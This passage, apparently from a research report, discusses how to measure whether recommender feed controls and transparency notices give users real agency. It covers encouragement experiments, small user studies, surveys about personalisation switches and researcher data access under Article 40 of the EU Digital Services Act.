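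| | No prompt | Prompt | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers who use the slider | 10% | 30% | 20 percentage points |
| Average agency | 4.00 | 4.05 | 0.05 |

About 10% of viewers would use the slider anyway and 70% wouldn't use it even with the prompt. If the prompt affects agency only by getting people to use the slider, it makes no difference to either group. The whole increase must then come from the 20% whom the prompt moved:

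effect among those it moved = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

This avoids comparing people who chose to use the slider with people who didn't. But the result applies only to viewers who respond to a prompt. The 10% who found the slider on their own might gain more from it, and the 70% who ignored the message might gain nothing. A regulator deciding whether to require such a prompt would care more about the average gain of 0.05.

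The calculation also assumes that the prompt discourages nobody from using the slider, and that it affects agency only by getting people to use it. The second assumption is doubtful because the prompt, like an unread notice, may reassure people by itself. If this raised everyone's rating by 0.02, only 0.03 of the increase would come from using the slider, and the true effect on people who used it because of the prompt would be 0.15. The error would be larger with a weaker prompt. If the prompt had raised use by only 2 percentage points, reassurance worth 0.02 would by itself look like an effect of a full point.

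If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the experiment also needs about 12,600 viewers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.05. A large platform could find that many in minutes, but most research teams could not.

Mozilla's extra button was close to an encouragement, since it gave some people an easier way to send feedback. Its placebo version could be used to check the doubtful assumption that the button affects agency only by changing people's recommendations. If people with the placebo button felt more in control than people with no button, that assumption is false.

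The effect of prompts may also fade. Fabbri tested them on a short-video platform that showed YouTube clips and offered a range of controls. Two master's students, Jingyi Jia and Pablo Jerez Arnau, had developed the platform with Fabbri's help on the design. The analysis covered 33 people, who each received ten rounds of ten recommendations. In the fifth and sixth rounds, highlighted boxes suggested that they try particular controls. People used the controls more in those rounds, but use then gradually fell to about the level of the rounds without prompts. Star ratings and a menu of reasons for disliking a clip, which people had rarely used before the prompts, did get more use afterwards.

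Everyone saw the prompts at the same point, so the study can't separate their effect from boredom or growing familiarity. Of the 33 participants, 27 said they were willing to use the controls, yet use declined during a single session, so asking people whether they would use a control isn't enough.

Fabbri also looked in the logs for signs that the controls worked. In one example, a user gave one star to a popular video about mobile gaming, and the topic didn't appear in the next round. But the part of the system that recommends popular videos doesn't repeat a topic until it has gone through all the others, so it would have skipped mobile gaming anyway. With 220 topics and ten clips per round, the topic could easily have been missing from the other recommendations by chance. On an experimental platform like this one, researchers could usefully compute what the user would have received without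 the rating and compare it with her actual next round.

Fabbri's second study, with 20 people, tested an improved version. Ten used it alone, and ten had a researcher there to explain the controls and answer questions. Seven of the ten with guidance gave mostly positive answers to the general questions, compared with three of the ten without it. Fabbri takes this as a sign that people need some understanding of algorithms to benefit from controls, but acknowledges that participants may have wanted to please the researcher. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

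Across both groups, 65% said the interface made them feel able to influence the recommendations directly. Only 45% agreed that the controls helped them avoid content they didn't want, and 40% that they brought more of what they liked. This gap between feeling in control and getting a better feed is worth testing for on real platforms. The platform adapted to its users, which many mock-ups don't, but people used it for only one session (20 to 81 minutes in the second study) and had no reason to care what it learned about them.

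### What people say about their own feeds

Surveys about the feeds people already use avoid an artificial setting. In *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) asked 515 American adults which explanations of recommended posts they found in their own feeds and how they experienced them. This is a good way to learn what people notice amid everything else on the screen, but without random assignment it can't show whether the explanations changed how they feel.

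*Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies the explanations that major social media services display by features such as their placement, how much effort it takes to reach them and what users can do with them. It doesn't assess whether the explanations are true, which requires an audit like the one that found TikTok citing comments that an account had never posted.

*Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) compared several platforms. Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work, which would not have been clear from a satisfaction rating alone.

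Turning personalisation off is the simplest control. *More Than Justifications* (2025) analysed 586 answers to open questions about news recommenders. More than half of the participants were inclined to disable personalisation, most often because they worried about bias or filter bubbles or preferred general news. When asked what they needed to know to trust a recommender, most named the sources of its news items. A notice that explains only how the ranking works would omit those sources.

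People who turn personalisation off may not keep it off. At least one participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) turned it back on because the unpersonalised feed was much less relevant and engaging. In the same study, 21 participants had marked content as "not interested", and some of them felt that platforms responded slowly or not enough. A live experiment could offer a random half of users an easy switch and record how many still have personalisation off after a month. Those who switch back may have learned what they prefer, so a low final number wouldn't by itself show that the option was useless.

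### What Article 40 allows

Much of the data for such studies belongs to the platforms. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get some of it from very large platforms and search engines. One, Article 40(12), covers data that is already publicly accessible on the service. To use it, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Commission (2025).

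Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public. To get access, researchers must pass a vetting process and meet further conditions, including affiliation with a research institution. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that access covers only what is necessary and proportionate for research on systemic risks and on measures to reduce them.

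Public data would rarely be enough to study user control, because it doesn't include what a person's feed showed before and after they changed a setting. Non-public logs might be enough, but a researcher would have to connect the request for them to a systemic risk, for example by asking whether "Not interested" helps teenagers avoid content about extreme dieting. A general interest in whether people can direct their feeds might not qualify.

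The process for vetted researchers to request platform data has been in place since October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had yet obtained data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). On 19 May, the European Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help advance the first requests, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

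Researchers have also had problems getting access to public data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* lists inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. The Commission found that X had broken Article 40(12) by restricting who was eligible, delaying reviews and blocking independent access. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms can't use their contracts to ban researchers from scraping (automatically collecting data from public pages). It is less clear whether this protects audits with test accounts, since a personalised feed may not count as public.

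Even with full access to the logs, outside researchers would not know what people wanted or how much control they felt they had. They also could not randomly assign who sees a notice, because Article 40 covers access to data and not experiments on the service. They could combine the logs with a survey of users who agree to share their data, or study experiments the platform has already run if it has to hand over the results.
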